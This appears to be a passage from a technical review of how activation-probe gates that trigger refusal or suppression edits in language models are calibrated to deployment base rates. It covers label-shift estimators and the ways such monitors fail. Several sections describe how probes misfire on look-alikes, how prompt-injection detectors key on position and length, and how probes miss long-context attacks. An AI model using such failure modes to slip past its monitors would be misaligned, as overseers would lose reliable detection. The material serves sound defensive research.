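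Measuring calibration for each class separately, as Godau and colleagues did, reveals the problem. For example, the toy gate's average score for the concept is 0.16 when only 1% of inputs contain it. Iqbal and colleagues note that they did not evaluate calibration class by class. This may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

### Training data balanced on purpose

Clinical researchers often balance their training data when an outcome is rare, then apply the model to ordinary patients. Several studies have measured this mismatch, which also occurs when a suppression gate calibrated on balanced data is deployed.

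van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, simulated outcomes that affect 30%, 10% or 1% of patients. They fitted logistic regressions to the original data and to balanced versions of it. To balance the data, they discarded patients without the outcome, duplicated patients with it, or created synthetic patients by interpolating between real ones. They then tested every model on 100,000 new patients at the natural rate.

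The main measure was the calibration intercept, the constant that must be added to a model's log-odds to make its predictions right on average. If balancing changes only the class proportions, this constant should be log(π/(1 − π)), the same term as in the prior correction. For the three outcome rates, it should therefore be −0.8, −2.2 and −4.6. The measured medians after balancing were at most −0.7, −2.1 and −4.5, respectively. Without balancing, they were between −0.05 and 0.03. Refitting the intercept on the original data corrected nearly all of the error that balancing had caused.

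Balancing the classes did not improve how well the models ranked patients. The median AUC of models fitted to the original data was never lower than that of models fitted to balanced data. Discarding patients to balance the classes often made the ranking worse, especially when the outcome was rare and the training set was small.

The same study includes real data on 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, 20% of them malignant. The calibration intercepts after balancing were between −1.3 and −1.5, against a predicted value of about −1.4. If doctors had acted on every predicted risk above 30%, using the balanced models would have been worse than treating no one. Moving the threshold of the original model gave about the same true and false positive rates as balancing, without distorting the probabilities.

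Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, repeated the comparison on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients in total. Balancing changed the AUC by a median of 0.01 or less and made the predicted probabilities less accurate. The effect also appeared for a common outcome in one dataset of patients with sepsis or related conditions, where 92.6% of hospital admissions ended in survival. Balancing made the models underestimate survival, with calibration intercepts of 2.53 or 2.54 for all three balancing methods, compared with 2.53 from the formula.

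The formula doesn't always work this well. For a model predicting death within 48 hours in intensive care, which occurred in 4.6% of cases, it gives an intercept of −3.0. Balancing the data by discarding patients produced an intercept of −3.2, but duplicating patients produced −0.9 and creating synthetic ones produced −0.4. A flexible model can probably memorise the duplicated patients, so the extra copies hardly raise its predictions for other patients. Applying the full correction to such a model would make its predictions far too low.

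Other studies of flexible models found similar results. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) shows that the formula is unsuitable for one type of balanced random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) compared balancing methods on two kinds of tree-based model and found that discarding common cases did damage that grew steeply with the imbalance, while adding synthetic rare cases did little damage.

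Most gates in published suppression methods are simpler than this. A logistic regression like the one in DSAS is close to the case van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested, so the formula should describe its scores fairly well. A developer with a more flexible gate can check this by comparing the gate's average score on held-out traffic with the concept's known rate there.

### The missing experiment

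In suppression, a wrong decision by the gate matters only if it changes the model's response. The detector studies can't show how often a needless edit makes the response worse.

The harm from needless firings of the gate probably depends on the edit. Without a gate, CAST's refusal vector made Hermes 2 Pro refuse most harmless prompts, so most needless firings probably produce a refusal. With a milder edit, such as one against flattery, users might not notice most needless firings, and the gate's error rates would then overstate the harm.

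Two experiments on steered models come close to filling the gap. In the first, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues changed the class weights of DSAS gates, which mimics a change of base rate in calibration but not in deployment. In the second, from *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched the features of a sparse autoencoder to labels such as "baseball", then steered a model with the matched features and had another model rate the text.

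Jørgensen and Hansen chose features using a version of F1 that rescales the false positives to an assumed base rate. Their results were particularly sensitive to that rate, and they settled on 0.001 after a few rounds of manual tuning on the steered text. The base rate assumed in calibration can therefore change what a steered model writes. But they added concepts rather than suppressing them, and they did not vary how often the concept occurs in deployment.

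The missing experiment would use two fixed pools of prompts, one with the concept and one without, each split into a calibration part and a test part. Only the share drawn from each pool would change. For most methods, varying the deployment mix requires no extra generation, because each response depends only on its own prompt. Weighting the results for the two test pools by π and 1 − π gives the result at any base rate π. Comparing ways of calibrating the same method does require new runs.

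| Calibration | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| Balanced data | How current practice performs |
| Balanced data, with the threshold corrected for the base rate | Whether a correction afterwards is enough |
| Data at the deployment rate, same total size | Whether matching the rate is worth having fewer positive examples |
| Same positive examples as the balanced set, many more benign ones | Whether any gain comes from extra data rather than from the proportions |
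| Balanced data, with the strength chosen for the base rate | Whether the strength matters more than the threshold |

Base rates of 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 50% and 90% would cover most of the range found in deployment. The experiment would also need the unedited model and an ungated edit for comparison. The weighting shortcut does not apply to methods that adapt to the traffic they receive, such as erasure around the average deployment activation, so these would have to run separately on each mix. These runs should include a resampled set with unchanged proportions, since Iqbal and colleagues found that resampling alone can raise the measured calibration error by up to 1.4 points.

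CAST, which turns steering on or off, and DSAS, which adjusts its strength, would be natural choices for the gates. A gate that doesn't depend on the class proportions would be a useful control, and *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) describes a candidate. This gate weakens or disables steering on prompts that lie far from the examples used to build the steering method, and a chosen percentile of reference scores determines where the weakening starts. One version measures distance only to examples of the undesired behaviour, so adding benign examples to the calibration set should leave it unchanged.

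The pool of harmless test prompts would have to be large. If a gate causes no needless refusals on 500 harmless prompts, the true rate could be as high as 0.6%. At a base rate of 0.1%, that would mean six needless refusals for every input with the concept. If there are also none on 50,000 harmless prompts, the upper limit falls to 0.006%. Testing an on/off gate would not require generating responses to all 50,000, because the gate changes the response only where it fires. If it fires on 2% of them, the researchers need edited and unedited responses for only 1,000 prompts, as long as they fix the random choices in generation. A thousand prompts with the concept would be enough to measure the benefit to within about three percentage points.

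If the calculations carry over to steered models, correcting the threshold of an on/off gate at a base rate of 1% should remove most needless refusals, but the gate would miss more concept inputs. For a graded gate, the class-weight experiment suggests a smaller gain. If the correction made no difference even for the on/off gate, it would probably be because the edit rarely changes the response to inputs near the threshold. Developers could then worry less about the base rate than the detector studies suggest.

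## Can the deployment base rate be estimated from unlabelled activations?

To correct a gate for the deployment base rate π, developers need to know π, and they usually don't. They could estimate it by labelling traffic by hand, but this is slow when the concept is rare. Under label shift, they can instead estimate π from unlabelled activations, which the model computes anyway. This estimate can be accurate enough to use for a common concept, but for a rare one its accuracy depends mostly on how precisely the developer knows the gate's false positive rate.

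### What the scores reveal

Under label shift, the scores within each class have the same distribution in deployment as in calibration. The scores of all traffic are then a mixture of two known curves in an unknown proportion:

$$q(s) = \pi f_1(s) + (1-\pi) f_0(s),$$

where $f_1$ is the distribution of scores among concept inputs, $f_0$ the distribution among benign ones, and $q$ the distribution in deployment. Balanced calibration data gives the first two and unlabelled traffic gives the third. If $f_1$ and $f_0$ differ, only one value of π makes the equation hold. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, prove the general version, in which the score distributions of the classes must be linearly independent.

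Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) point out in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because otherwise a change in the scores could have any cause. They consider label shift plausible when the class produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms, or when a classifier has been trained on artificially balanced classes. Suppression gates meet the second condition, and arguably the first, since the intention to cause harm shapes a harmful prompt. All the estimators discussed here assume label shift.

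### Correcting the share of firings

Estimating π as the share of inputs on which the gate fires gives a value that is far too high when the concept is rare. The toy gate with the balanced threshold fires on 89.4% of concept inputs and 10.6% of benign ones, so at a base rate of 1% it fires on 11.3% of all inputs.

The correction follows from writing the flagged share φ in terms of the two error rates, φ = π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR, and solving for π:

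$$\hat\pi = \frac{\varphi - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}.$$

For the toy gate, this gives (0.1135 − 0.1056)/(0.8944 − 0.1056) = 1.0%. With more than two classes, the equation becomes a system of equations, and the error rates become a confusion matrix, which lists how often the classifier assigns each label to examples of each class.

Researchers have arrived at this method more than once. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) identifies it with "adjusted classify and count", which Forman described in 2008. Lipton and colleagues call it black-box shift estimation and acknowledge a 1966 forerunner in epidemiology. They also prove that the estimate converges to the true rate and give bounds on its error.

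The method requires labelled data to measure the gate's TPR and FPR, but it doesn't require calibrated probabilities. The gate can be biased or overconfident, as long as it fires at different rates on the two classes. Because the gate is a fixed function of the activation, its TPR and FPR stay the same in deployment if the distribution of activations within each class does. A developer who changes the threshold has to measure both rates again.

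The labelled data should also be separate from the data used to fit the gate. In the simulation described earlier, Saerens and colleagues estimated the confusion matrix on the training set. Their average estimate of the first class's share of the test set was 18.1% when the true share was 10%, and 80.9% when it was 90%. A likely reason is that a classifier makes fewer errors on its own training data than on new data. The correction then uses too low a false positive rate, so the extra false positives inflate the estimate for the rare class.

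### Expectation-maximisation

The second method, also from Saerens and colleagues, uses the scores themselves instead of the decisions. It is an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between guessing the missing labels and updating the rate. It starts from the rate in the calibration data, here 50%. In each round it applies the prior correction to every score, using the current estimate of π, and then takes the average of the corrected scores as the next estimate:

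$$\pi_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the corrected score of input $k$ and $N$ is the number of inputs.

Suppose five inputs have balanced scores of 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1.

| Balanced score | Round 1, using π = 50% | Round 2, using π = 32% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.809 |
| 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.168 |
| 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.105 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
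| Average (next estimate) | 0.320 | 0.236 |

The scores already assume a rate of 50%, so the first round leaves them unchanged, and their average is 32%. The second round multiplies the top score's odds of 9 to 1 by 0.32/0.68, which gives 4.2 to 1, or a score of 0.809. The other scores fall too, and the average drops to 23.6%. A third round gives 19.8%, and the estimate eventually settles at 15.7%, where the assumed rate equals the average of the corrected scores.

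Each round raises the likelihood of the observed scores or leaves it unchanged, until the estimate reaches a maximum. Saerens and colleagues warned that this might be only a local maximum. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020) later proved in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that the log-likelihood is concave, so any local maximum is also a global one.

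In the simulation, EM was more accurate than the confusion matrix. It estimated a true rate of 10% as 14.7% and a true rate of 90% as 85.6%. On three medical datasets with a true rate of 20%, its estimates were 24.8%, 18.0% and 24.6%. On the diabetes dataset, correcting the classifier with the estimated rate raised its accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3%, compared with 78.3% when it was corrected with the true rate.

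### Why EM needs calibrated scores

EM treats every score as a probability, so an error in the scores causes an error in the estimated rate. Garg and colleagues show this with a classifier that outputs only two values. Suppose the toy gate also outputs two scores, one when it fires and one when it doesn't. On balanced data, 89.4% of its firings are correct, so the calibrated scores are 0.894 and 0.106. With these scores, EM recovers the true rate of 1%.

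If the gate outputs scores of 0.92 and 0.08 instead, EM estimates 4.0%. With scores of 0.99 and 0.01, the estimate is 10.6%, barely better than counting firings. With slightly underconfident scores of 0.87 and 0.13, the estimate is zero. The gate makes identical decisions in all of these cases. The first case's error of 2.6 points is within the range measured for the DSAS gates.

In this example, the error in the estimated rate is proportional to the miscalibration and to the distance between the true rate and 50%, so a gate calibrated on balanced data and used for a rare concept is close to the worst case. More traffic doesn't remove this error. Garg and colleagues split the error of EM into a part that shrinks as unlabelled data accumulates and a part due to miscalibration, which only better calibration can reduce.

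Garg and colleagues also explain how the two methods are related. Replacing each score with the gate's decision, and looking up how often that decision is right on labelled data, is a form of calibration. It is reliable, but it is coarse because it treats scores of 0.51 and 0.99 alike. When they gave the likelihood method these coarse scores, it performed about as well as the confusion matrix. With finer calibrated scores, its mean squared error was 2 to 10 times lower, depending on the size of the shift. The advantage therefore comes mainly from the information in the scores rather than the algorithm. The experiments used two overlapping bell curves and two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs).

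### Bias correction and regularisation

Temperature scaling is often not enough for EM. Alexandari and colleagues found that it left systematic biases, so a classifier's average prediction for a class differed from the class's actual share. To correct this, they added a constant for each class, fitted on held-out labelled data. For two classes, this amounts to Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an intercept to the log-odds.

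They compared the methods on shifted versions of several image datasets. For each class, they squared the error in the estimated ratio of its deployment share to its calibration share, then averaged over the ten classes. The table gives the median of this average, multiplied by 10,000, for 8,000 labelled and 8,000 unlabelled images.

| Setting | EM | Confusion matrix | Regularised confusion matrix |
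|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, severe shift, no calibration | 79.5 | 9.2 | 9.0 |
| CIFAR-10, severe shift, bias-corrected | 2.2 | 10.4 | 9.3 |
| MNIST, one digit at 90%, bias-corrected | 2.8 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| MNIST, one digit at 1%, bias-corrected | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Calibration turned EM from the worst method on CIFAR-10 into the best. Its advantage was large when one class became dominant, but when one digit fell to 1%, the three methods were nearly equal, with typical errors of about 0.2 percentage points in a class's share. An estimate with that error would be tolerable for a concept with a base rate of 1% but useless for one at 0.1%. Errors would probably be larger for most behaviours, which are much harder to tell apart than digits.

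EM also needs a value for the calibration rate. One option is the share of positive labels, which is 50% for balanced data. Another is the classifier's average score on held-out data, which Alexandari and colleagues use. They prove that only this choice makes EM estimate no change when nothing has changed, and the typed-decision experiments described earlier supported it. However, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) found in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* that the share of positive labels gave better results on image data for poorly calibrated classifiers. With a good intercept the two values are nearly equal, so correcting the calibration is safer than relying on either choice.

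The confusion-matrix method has a different weakness, which is that it divides by TPR − FPR. If the gate barely separates the classes, small errors in the measured rates become large errors in the estimate. Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, add a penalty that pulls the estimate towards no shift, and optionally shrink it further by a factor λ between 0 and 1. Their simplest rule ignores the estimate if there are too few unlabelled inputs and uses it in full otherwise. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, they report weight errors an order of magnitude smaller than those of earlier methods when samples and shifts were large.

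For a gate fitted on balanced data, though, "no shift" means a base rate of 50%. If the raw estimate is 1% and λ is one half, the shrunken estimate is 25.5%. Shrinking the estimate towards 50% reduces its variance but makes little sense if the developer already knows the concept is rare.

The Bayesian method in *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators* (Ziegler and Czyż, 2023) can use that knowledge. It starts from a prior distribution over the possible rates and updates it with the gate's firings and measured error rates. This gives a range of plausible rates, which can't be negative, whereas the confusion-matrix formula can return a negative number. If the gate carries no information, the method returns the prior. In the paper's simulations, where one class of five made up 50% to 90% of the data, the method's single best estimates were about as accurate as those of established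 methods, so its main benefit is the range. *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (Kimura, 2025) extends the idea by letting similar classes share information, which makes estimates for rare classes more stable. That could help with many related categories of harm, but it would help little with a gate that has only two classes.

### LEIP

The most recent of these methods, LEIP, comes from Zhang and colleagues. It first counts the predicted labels of the inputs on which the classifier is most confident. It then goes through the remaining inputs from most to least confident, corrects each score with the class shares counted so far, and adds the resulting label to the count. Finally, it corrects all the scores with the final shares and counts the labels again. Because LEIP uses only the top label for each input, the exact probabilities matter less than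 they do for EM.

On CIFAR-10, with bias-corrected scores and 2,500 labelled images, LEIP had a lower mean squared error than EM or the regularised confusion matrix. Under a severe shift, the errors were 0.0021 for LEIP, 0.0032 for EM and 0.0047 for the regularised confusion matrix. Under a moderate shift, they were 0.0006, 0.0012 and 0.0015 respectively. Without calibration, the regularised confusion matrix did best under the severe shift, with an error of 0.0053 compared with 0.0126 for LEIP. Zhang and colleagues tested only CIFAR-10 and MNIST, which both have ten classes.

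LEIP looks less suitable when the concept is rare and the gate is mediocre. It relies on nearly all the confident labels being correct, but when the concept is rare, most of a gate's firings can be wrong even at high confidence. For the toy gate with perfectly calibrated scores and unlimited data, LEIP estimates a rate of about 1.7% when the true rate is 1%, and about 1.0% when it is 0.1%. EM would recover both rates exactly under these conditions.

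Zhang and colleagues also report that applying the estimated rates improved accuracy slightly under the severe shift but considerably lowered the average share of each class that the classifier found. The corrected threshold had a similar effect on the toy gate.

### How precise is the estimate for a rare concept?

The formula for the corrected share also shows what limits it. Its standard error is approximately

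$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\pi) \approx \frac{1}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}\sqrt{\frac{\varphi(1-\varphi)}{m} + \frac{(1-\pi)^2\,\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{n_-} + \frac{\pi^2\,\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{n_+}},$$

where $m$ is the number of unlabelled inputs, and $n_-$ and $n_+$ are the numbers of labelled benign and concept inputs used to measure the error rates. When π is small, the last term nearly vanishes but the middle one stays at full size. The precision of the false positive rate therefore matters far more than that of the true positive rate.

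The table gives the standard error from each source, in percentage points, for two gates at a true base rate of 1%. The first gate has a TPR of 78% and an FPR of 22%, roughly what a DSAS gate would achieve as an on/off switch, with the FPR measured on 300 benign examples. The second has a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 0.1%, with the FPR measured on 10,000 benign examples. Both cases use 300 labelled concept inputs and 10,000 unlabelled inputs.

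| Source of error | First gate | Second gate |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled sample | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| False positive rate | 4.2 | 0.06 |
| True positive rate | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Total | 4.3 | 0.18 |

With the first gate, an estimate of a 1% base rate has a standard error of 4.3 percentage points and would be negative about 40% of the time. Using a million unlabelled inputs would reduce the standard error only to 4.2 points. For the second gate, it would reduce the standard error to 0.09 points, because uncertainty in that gate's false positive rate contributes only 0.06 points. A developer would need more than 500,000 labelled benign examples to reduce the same contribution to 0.1 points for the first gate.

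Raising the first gate's threshold does not fully solve the problem. If its scores follow bell curves, a false positive rate of 0.1% leaves a true positive rate of about 6%. Even if the false positive rate were measured on 10,000 benign examples, its sampling error would add an error of 0.5 percentage points to the base rate estimate. The second gate needs a much better probe, with an AUC of about 0.986 under the same assumption.

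Even the second gate gives an imprecise estimate at a base rate of 0.076%, the measured rate of severe reality distortion in Claude conversations. The uncertainty from its false positive rate is 0.06 percentage points, almost as large as the base rate itself, and reducing it to 0.02 would take about 100,000 benign examples. Unchecked traffic can't serve as the benign set because it contains the concept at the rate the developer is trying to estimate. The measured "false positive rate" would equal the share of traffic flagged, so the estimate would always be zero.

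Labelling a few of the gate's firings would help more, because it would measure the gate's precision in deployment. π equals the flagged share times that precision, divided by the true positive rate. In a million inputs at a base rate of 0.076%, the second gate fires about 1,380 times. Checking 300 of those firings by hand, with the true positive rate again measured on 300 examples, gives a standard error of about 0.009 percentage points. This estimate needs some labels, but it doesn't depend on a false positive rate measured elsewhere.

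EM avoids some of this error by using the full scores. Garg and colleagues tested a case with one class at 1%, and EM had a lower error than the confusion matrix at every sample size, but they gave EM the true probabilities. A real gate has to learn from labelled data how rarely benign inputs reach very high scores, and a few hundred benign examples contain hardly any such inputs. A shortage of benign data therefore limits both methods, because the confusion matrix needs an estimate of the false positive rate and EM needs calibrated scores.

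All of these standard errors assume independent inputs. Tokens from the same conversation are not independent, and neither are conversations with the same user, so a million tokens may provide only as much information as a few thousand independent observations. A developer can account for this by resampling whole conversations or users when computing the standard errors.

### Rates that drift

A single estimate goes out of date if users or topics change, and the simplest response is to test for a change before correcting anything. Lipton and colleagues prove that under label shift, the distribution of a classifier's outputs changes exactly when the class proportions do, so a developer can compare last month's outputs with this month's. Saerens and colleagues use a likelihood-ratio test for the same purpose. In their simulation, it detected every change of 10 percentage points or more in all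 ten runs and raised no false alarms when the rate stayed at 50%.

Changes in the base rate are also easier to measure than the base rate itself. An error in the false positive rate shifts every day's estimate by nearly the same amount, so it mostly cancels when the developer subtracts one day's estimate from another's. With 100,000 inputs a day and a base rate of 0.1%, the second gate's estimates vary from day to day by about 0.025 points. If the rate doubled to 0.2%, the increase would be 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, even if the developer was unsure of both rates. The first gate's estimates would vary from day to day by 0.23 points, too much for the developer to detect the change.

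Averaging over more days reduces this noise but makes the estimate slower to follow real changes. Work on online label shift tries to balance the two. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) considers a stream of unlabelled data in which class proportions may change at every step but the distribution within each class stays fixed. It evaluates an algorithm by dynamic regret, the loss in excess of that of the best model for each moment. The best single model for the whole period would be too lenient a benchmark, because no fixed model suits every rate. Dynamic regret can't stay low if the rate jumps arbitrarily, so any guarantee has to depend on the amount of drift.

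In *Online Label Shift*, Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023) turn the problem into online regression, in which an algorithm tracks the changing class proportions from noisy estimates. Their method achieves optimal dynamic regret without knowing in advance how much the rate will drift. In experiments with simulated and real shifts, it often improved accuracy by 1% to 3%. Accuracy is a poor measure for a rare concept, but the tracking is still useful if each new batch of traffic contains enough concept inputs to show a change.

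### When suppression changes its own measurements

The estimators assume that deployment activations are distributed like calibration activations from the same class. Suppression changes activations, so it can violate this assumption by itself. No published study appears to have measured this effect, but it follows from the requirement that the gate's error rates be the same in deployment as in calibration.

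Suppose a developer reads the second gate's scores after the edit, and the edit reduces the share of concept inputs that the gate flags from 50% to 10%. At a true base rate of 1%, the flagged share of all inputs falls from 0.60% to 0.20%, and the formula returns a base rate of 0.2%. If the developer then raises the threshold to suit this lower rate, the gate suppresses less, more of the concept shows up in the activations, and the next estimate rises. Depending on how strongly the threshold responds, the estimate may settle too low or swing back and forth.

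The remedy is to measure activations that the edit has not affected. Within a single pass through the model, that means measuring at a layer before the first edited one. CAST's scores for the first message in a conversation are unaffected because CAST edits only the response. Methods that edit several layers need more care, because a gate in a later layer uses activations that earlier edits have changed.

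Using activations from an early layer doesn't avoid the edit's effects once the model has started to write, because the edit changes which words the model chooses, and those words are fed back in at the first layer. In a long conversation, the user also responds to the edited replies. Someone whose request the model refuses may rephrase it five times or give up, which changes the true rate of harmful prompts as well as the measured one. An estimator applied to prompts would measure this change correctly, but not what the rate would have been without suppression.

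For behaviours that appear only in the model's own replies, such as sycophancy, activations upstream of the edit may show no sign of the behaviour. The relevant rate is how often the unedited model would show the behaviour, so the developer needs a sample of unedited replies to estimate it. One option is to switch suppression off for a random 1% of conversations. With a million conversations a day and a base rate of 1%, about 100 of these unsuppressed conversations would contain the behaviour each day. This may be acceptable if the behaviour is flattery, but hardly if the model is confirming users' delusions.

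Another option is to run the unedited model in the background on a random sample of conversations, record its activations and discard its replies. Users never see an unsuppressed answer, and the method only adds computing time. One pass over the prompt is enough for a concept in the prompt, but the model must also write the reply if the concept is a behaviour in the reply. At a rate of 0.1%, 10,000 such runs would give the second gate's estimate a sampling error of 0.08 percentage points, nearly as large as the rate itself, and a million runs would reduce the error to 0.008. Earlier edited replies still influence what users write next, so the first exchange of each conversation gives the cleanest estimate.

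## What if the inputs within each class change too?

The corrections described so far assume label shift, under which a gate's true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) are the same in deployment as in calibration. Often they differ, because deployment includes look-alikes, benign inputs that resemble the concept much more closely than the benign calibration examples did, as well as concept inputs with unfamiliar wording. Even a developer who knows the exact base rate would then combine it with the wrong TPR and FPR.

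### Why calibration examples are too easy

Label shift is plausible when the class produces the input. But the benign class is everything without the concept, and its make-up depends on who uses the product and for what. A contrast set replaces that variety with convenient examples. The CAST data, for example, contrasts harmful prompts with random Alpaca instructions, most of which have nothing to do with harm.

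Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on similar pairs of datasets. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. But a classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95%, so wording alone nearly separates the classes. The researchers then had a language model make the harmful prompts harmless while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these rewritten prompts as benign. When the researchers also paraphrased the rewritten prompts for two of the datasets, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%, so the probes had mostly learned how harmful requests are phrased.

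Results were no more stable for inputs that contain the concept. Probes trained on one set of harmful prompts detected between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts in two other sets.

Legitimate requests are especially hard to distinguish from harmful ones on the same topic. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, fitted difference-of-averages probes for five models, using harmful prompts from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca. Each threshold was low enough to catch about 95% of the harmful prompts. Schwarz then applied the probes unchanged to 70 harmful requests, each paired with a legitimate one on the same topic. The probes flagged 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones.

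The same probes flagged at most 1.2% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which contain alarming words in harmless contexts, such as a question about killing a Python process. Wang and colleagues' probes, which used a different layer and type of classifier, flagged 40% to 80% of the same prompts. A good result on one set of look-alikes is therefore weak evidence that probes will handle another, though a developer could easily mistake it for proof.

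A new threshold would only partly solve the problem, because the ranking had also worsened, with AUC falling from above 0.99 to between 0.70 and 0.86. Even with thresholds refitted on matched pairs, the average of the two error rates was 23% to 33%. Other classifiers trained on the same easy data made the opposite mistake, flagging at most 21% of the legitimate requests but catching only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. When Schwarz trained classifiers on matched pairs for three of the models, the average error fell to between 4% and 11%. The activations therefore do contain the distinction between harmful and legitimate requests, but a probe can separate an easy contrast set without using it.

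### How far the error rates move

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) measured how error rates change between prompt sets. The probes were logistic regressions trained on XSTest, with the default threshold of 0.5. The test prompts came from OR-Bench, a benchmark for needless refusal, and from Alpaca.

| Model | Toxic prompts flagged | Benign prompts that sound harmful, flagged | Ordinary instructions flagged |
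|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 67% | 29% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 35% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 42% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81% | 29% | 0% |

The labels come from OR-Bench's own moderation process, so some of the "benign" prompts may be harmful. But the gap between the last two columns is too large for labelling errors to explain most of it.

For the Llama probe, the false positive rate is 35 times as high on benign prompts that sound harmful as on ordinary ones. Precision depends on the prior odds multiplied by TPR/FPR, so replacing the ordinary benign prompts with harmful-sounding ones lowers precision as much as a fall in the base rate from 26% to 1%.

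The true positive rate changed as well. Tsatsos tried a threshold that catches 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, and it caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts because they received lower scores than XSTest's unsafe ones.

Detectors that read text instead of activations have the same problem. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested two detectors trained to recognise prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in a model's input. On new data, one detector flagged 4.2% of benign prompts. It caught 8% of injections hidden in outside content and none of the openly harmful requests. The other caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of benign prompts.

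A better probe can reduce the loss in ranking. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, cite earlier work by Fomin in which classifiers lost 8 to 16 AUC points on datasets left out of training. They append a short instruction to classify the user's message and read the activation at the end of the instruction. This raised the average AUC on left-out datasets by up to about 4 points. They describe the gain as better ranking rather than recalibration, so the threshold would still need refitting.

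### More of the concept, or more look-alikes?

The share of flagged inputs can rise because the concept has become more common or because look-alikes have. The Llama probe, for example, flags 59% of toxic prompts, 35% of look-alikes and 1% of ordinary instructions. Suppose a developer measures the probe's false positive rate on ordinary instructions, then uses the corrected-share formula to estimate the base rate. The results for 100,000 inputs are as follows.

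| Traffic | Toxic inputs | Look-alikes | Flagged inputs | Estimated base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1,000 | 0 | 1,580 | 1% | 37% |
| More toxic inputs | 5,000 | 0 | 3,900 | 5% | 76% |
| More look-alikes | 1,000 | 6,820 | 3,900 | 5% | 15% |

The flagged share and the estimate are the same in the last two rows. Raising the assumed base rate from 1% to 5% multiplies the odds of toxicity at every score by 5.2, so the gate fires more readily. This is the right response if the flagged share rose because more inputs are toxic, but a mistake if it rose because of look-alikes, since 85% of the firings are then already false and a looser gate would add more false firings.

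Kale and Vishwanath (2026) provide a realistic case in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. Using six open models in simulated applications such as banking and travel booking, they trained probes to detect injections in the emails, files and other tool outputs that an AI agent reads. Probes trained on standard data flagged a median of 90% of harmless instructions to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. They also flagged 80% of "clean twins", which are the same moments in the same tasks without an injection. Injections in the standard data arrive at predictable points and make the text longer, so a classifier that saw only the position in the conversation and the text lengths reached an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98.

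Kale and Vishwanath used measured flag rates, not real traffic, to project how many alarms each probe would raise per million tool outputs if 1% contained an attack. With standard training and the default threshold, the projection rises from 315,000 alarms when no normal output contains a harmless instruction to 611,000 when half of them do. If the probe catches nearly all attacks, the corrected-share formula would give an estimated attack rate of about 44% after that rise, although the true rate stays at 1%.

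As a remedy, the researchers added clean twins and harmless text formatted like an attack to the training data. In applications seen in training, the probes then flagged 17% of clean twins, down from 80%, and 33% of harmless instructions, down from 90%. The projected alarms still rise from 74,000 to 191,000, which the formula would convert to an attack rate of about 14%. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but the probes caught only 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% after standard training. Training on harder benign examples therefore makes the gate less sensitive to look-alikes but doesn't make its error rates constant.

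A stricter threshold also helps. When Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold so that the standard probe flagged 1% of an application's own normal outputs, the probe still caught a median of 86% of successful attacks in the applications it had been trained on. The projected number of alarms started at only 18,000 but rose to 44,000 when half of the normal outputs contained harmless instructions.

### From short inputs to long ones

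Input length can also change within both classes. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They tested the probes on long prompts, made by surrounding harmful or ordinary coding requests with code. The long prompts containing ordinary requests averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

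The last column of the table shows the base rate that the corrected-share formula would return for long inputs if 1% of them were attacks and the developer used error rates measured on short inputs. This column is not from the study.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short benign inputs flagged | Long benign inputs flagged | Estimate when the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
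| Linear, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% | −0.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% | −0.2% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% | 91% |
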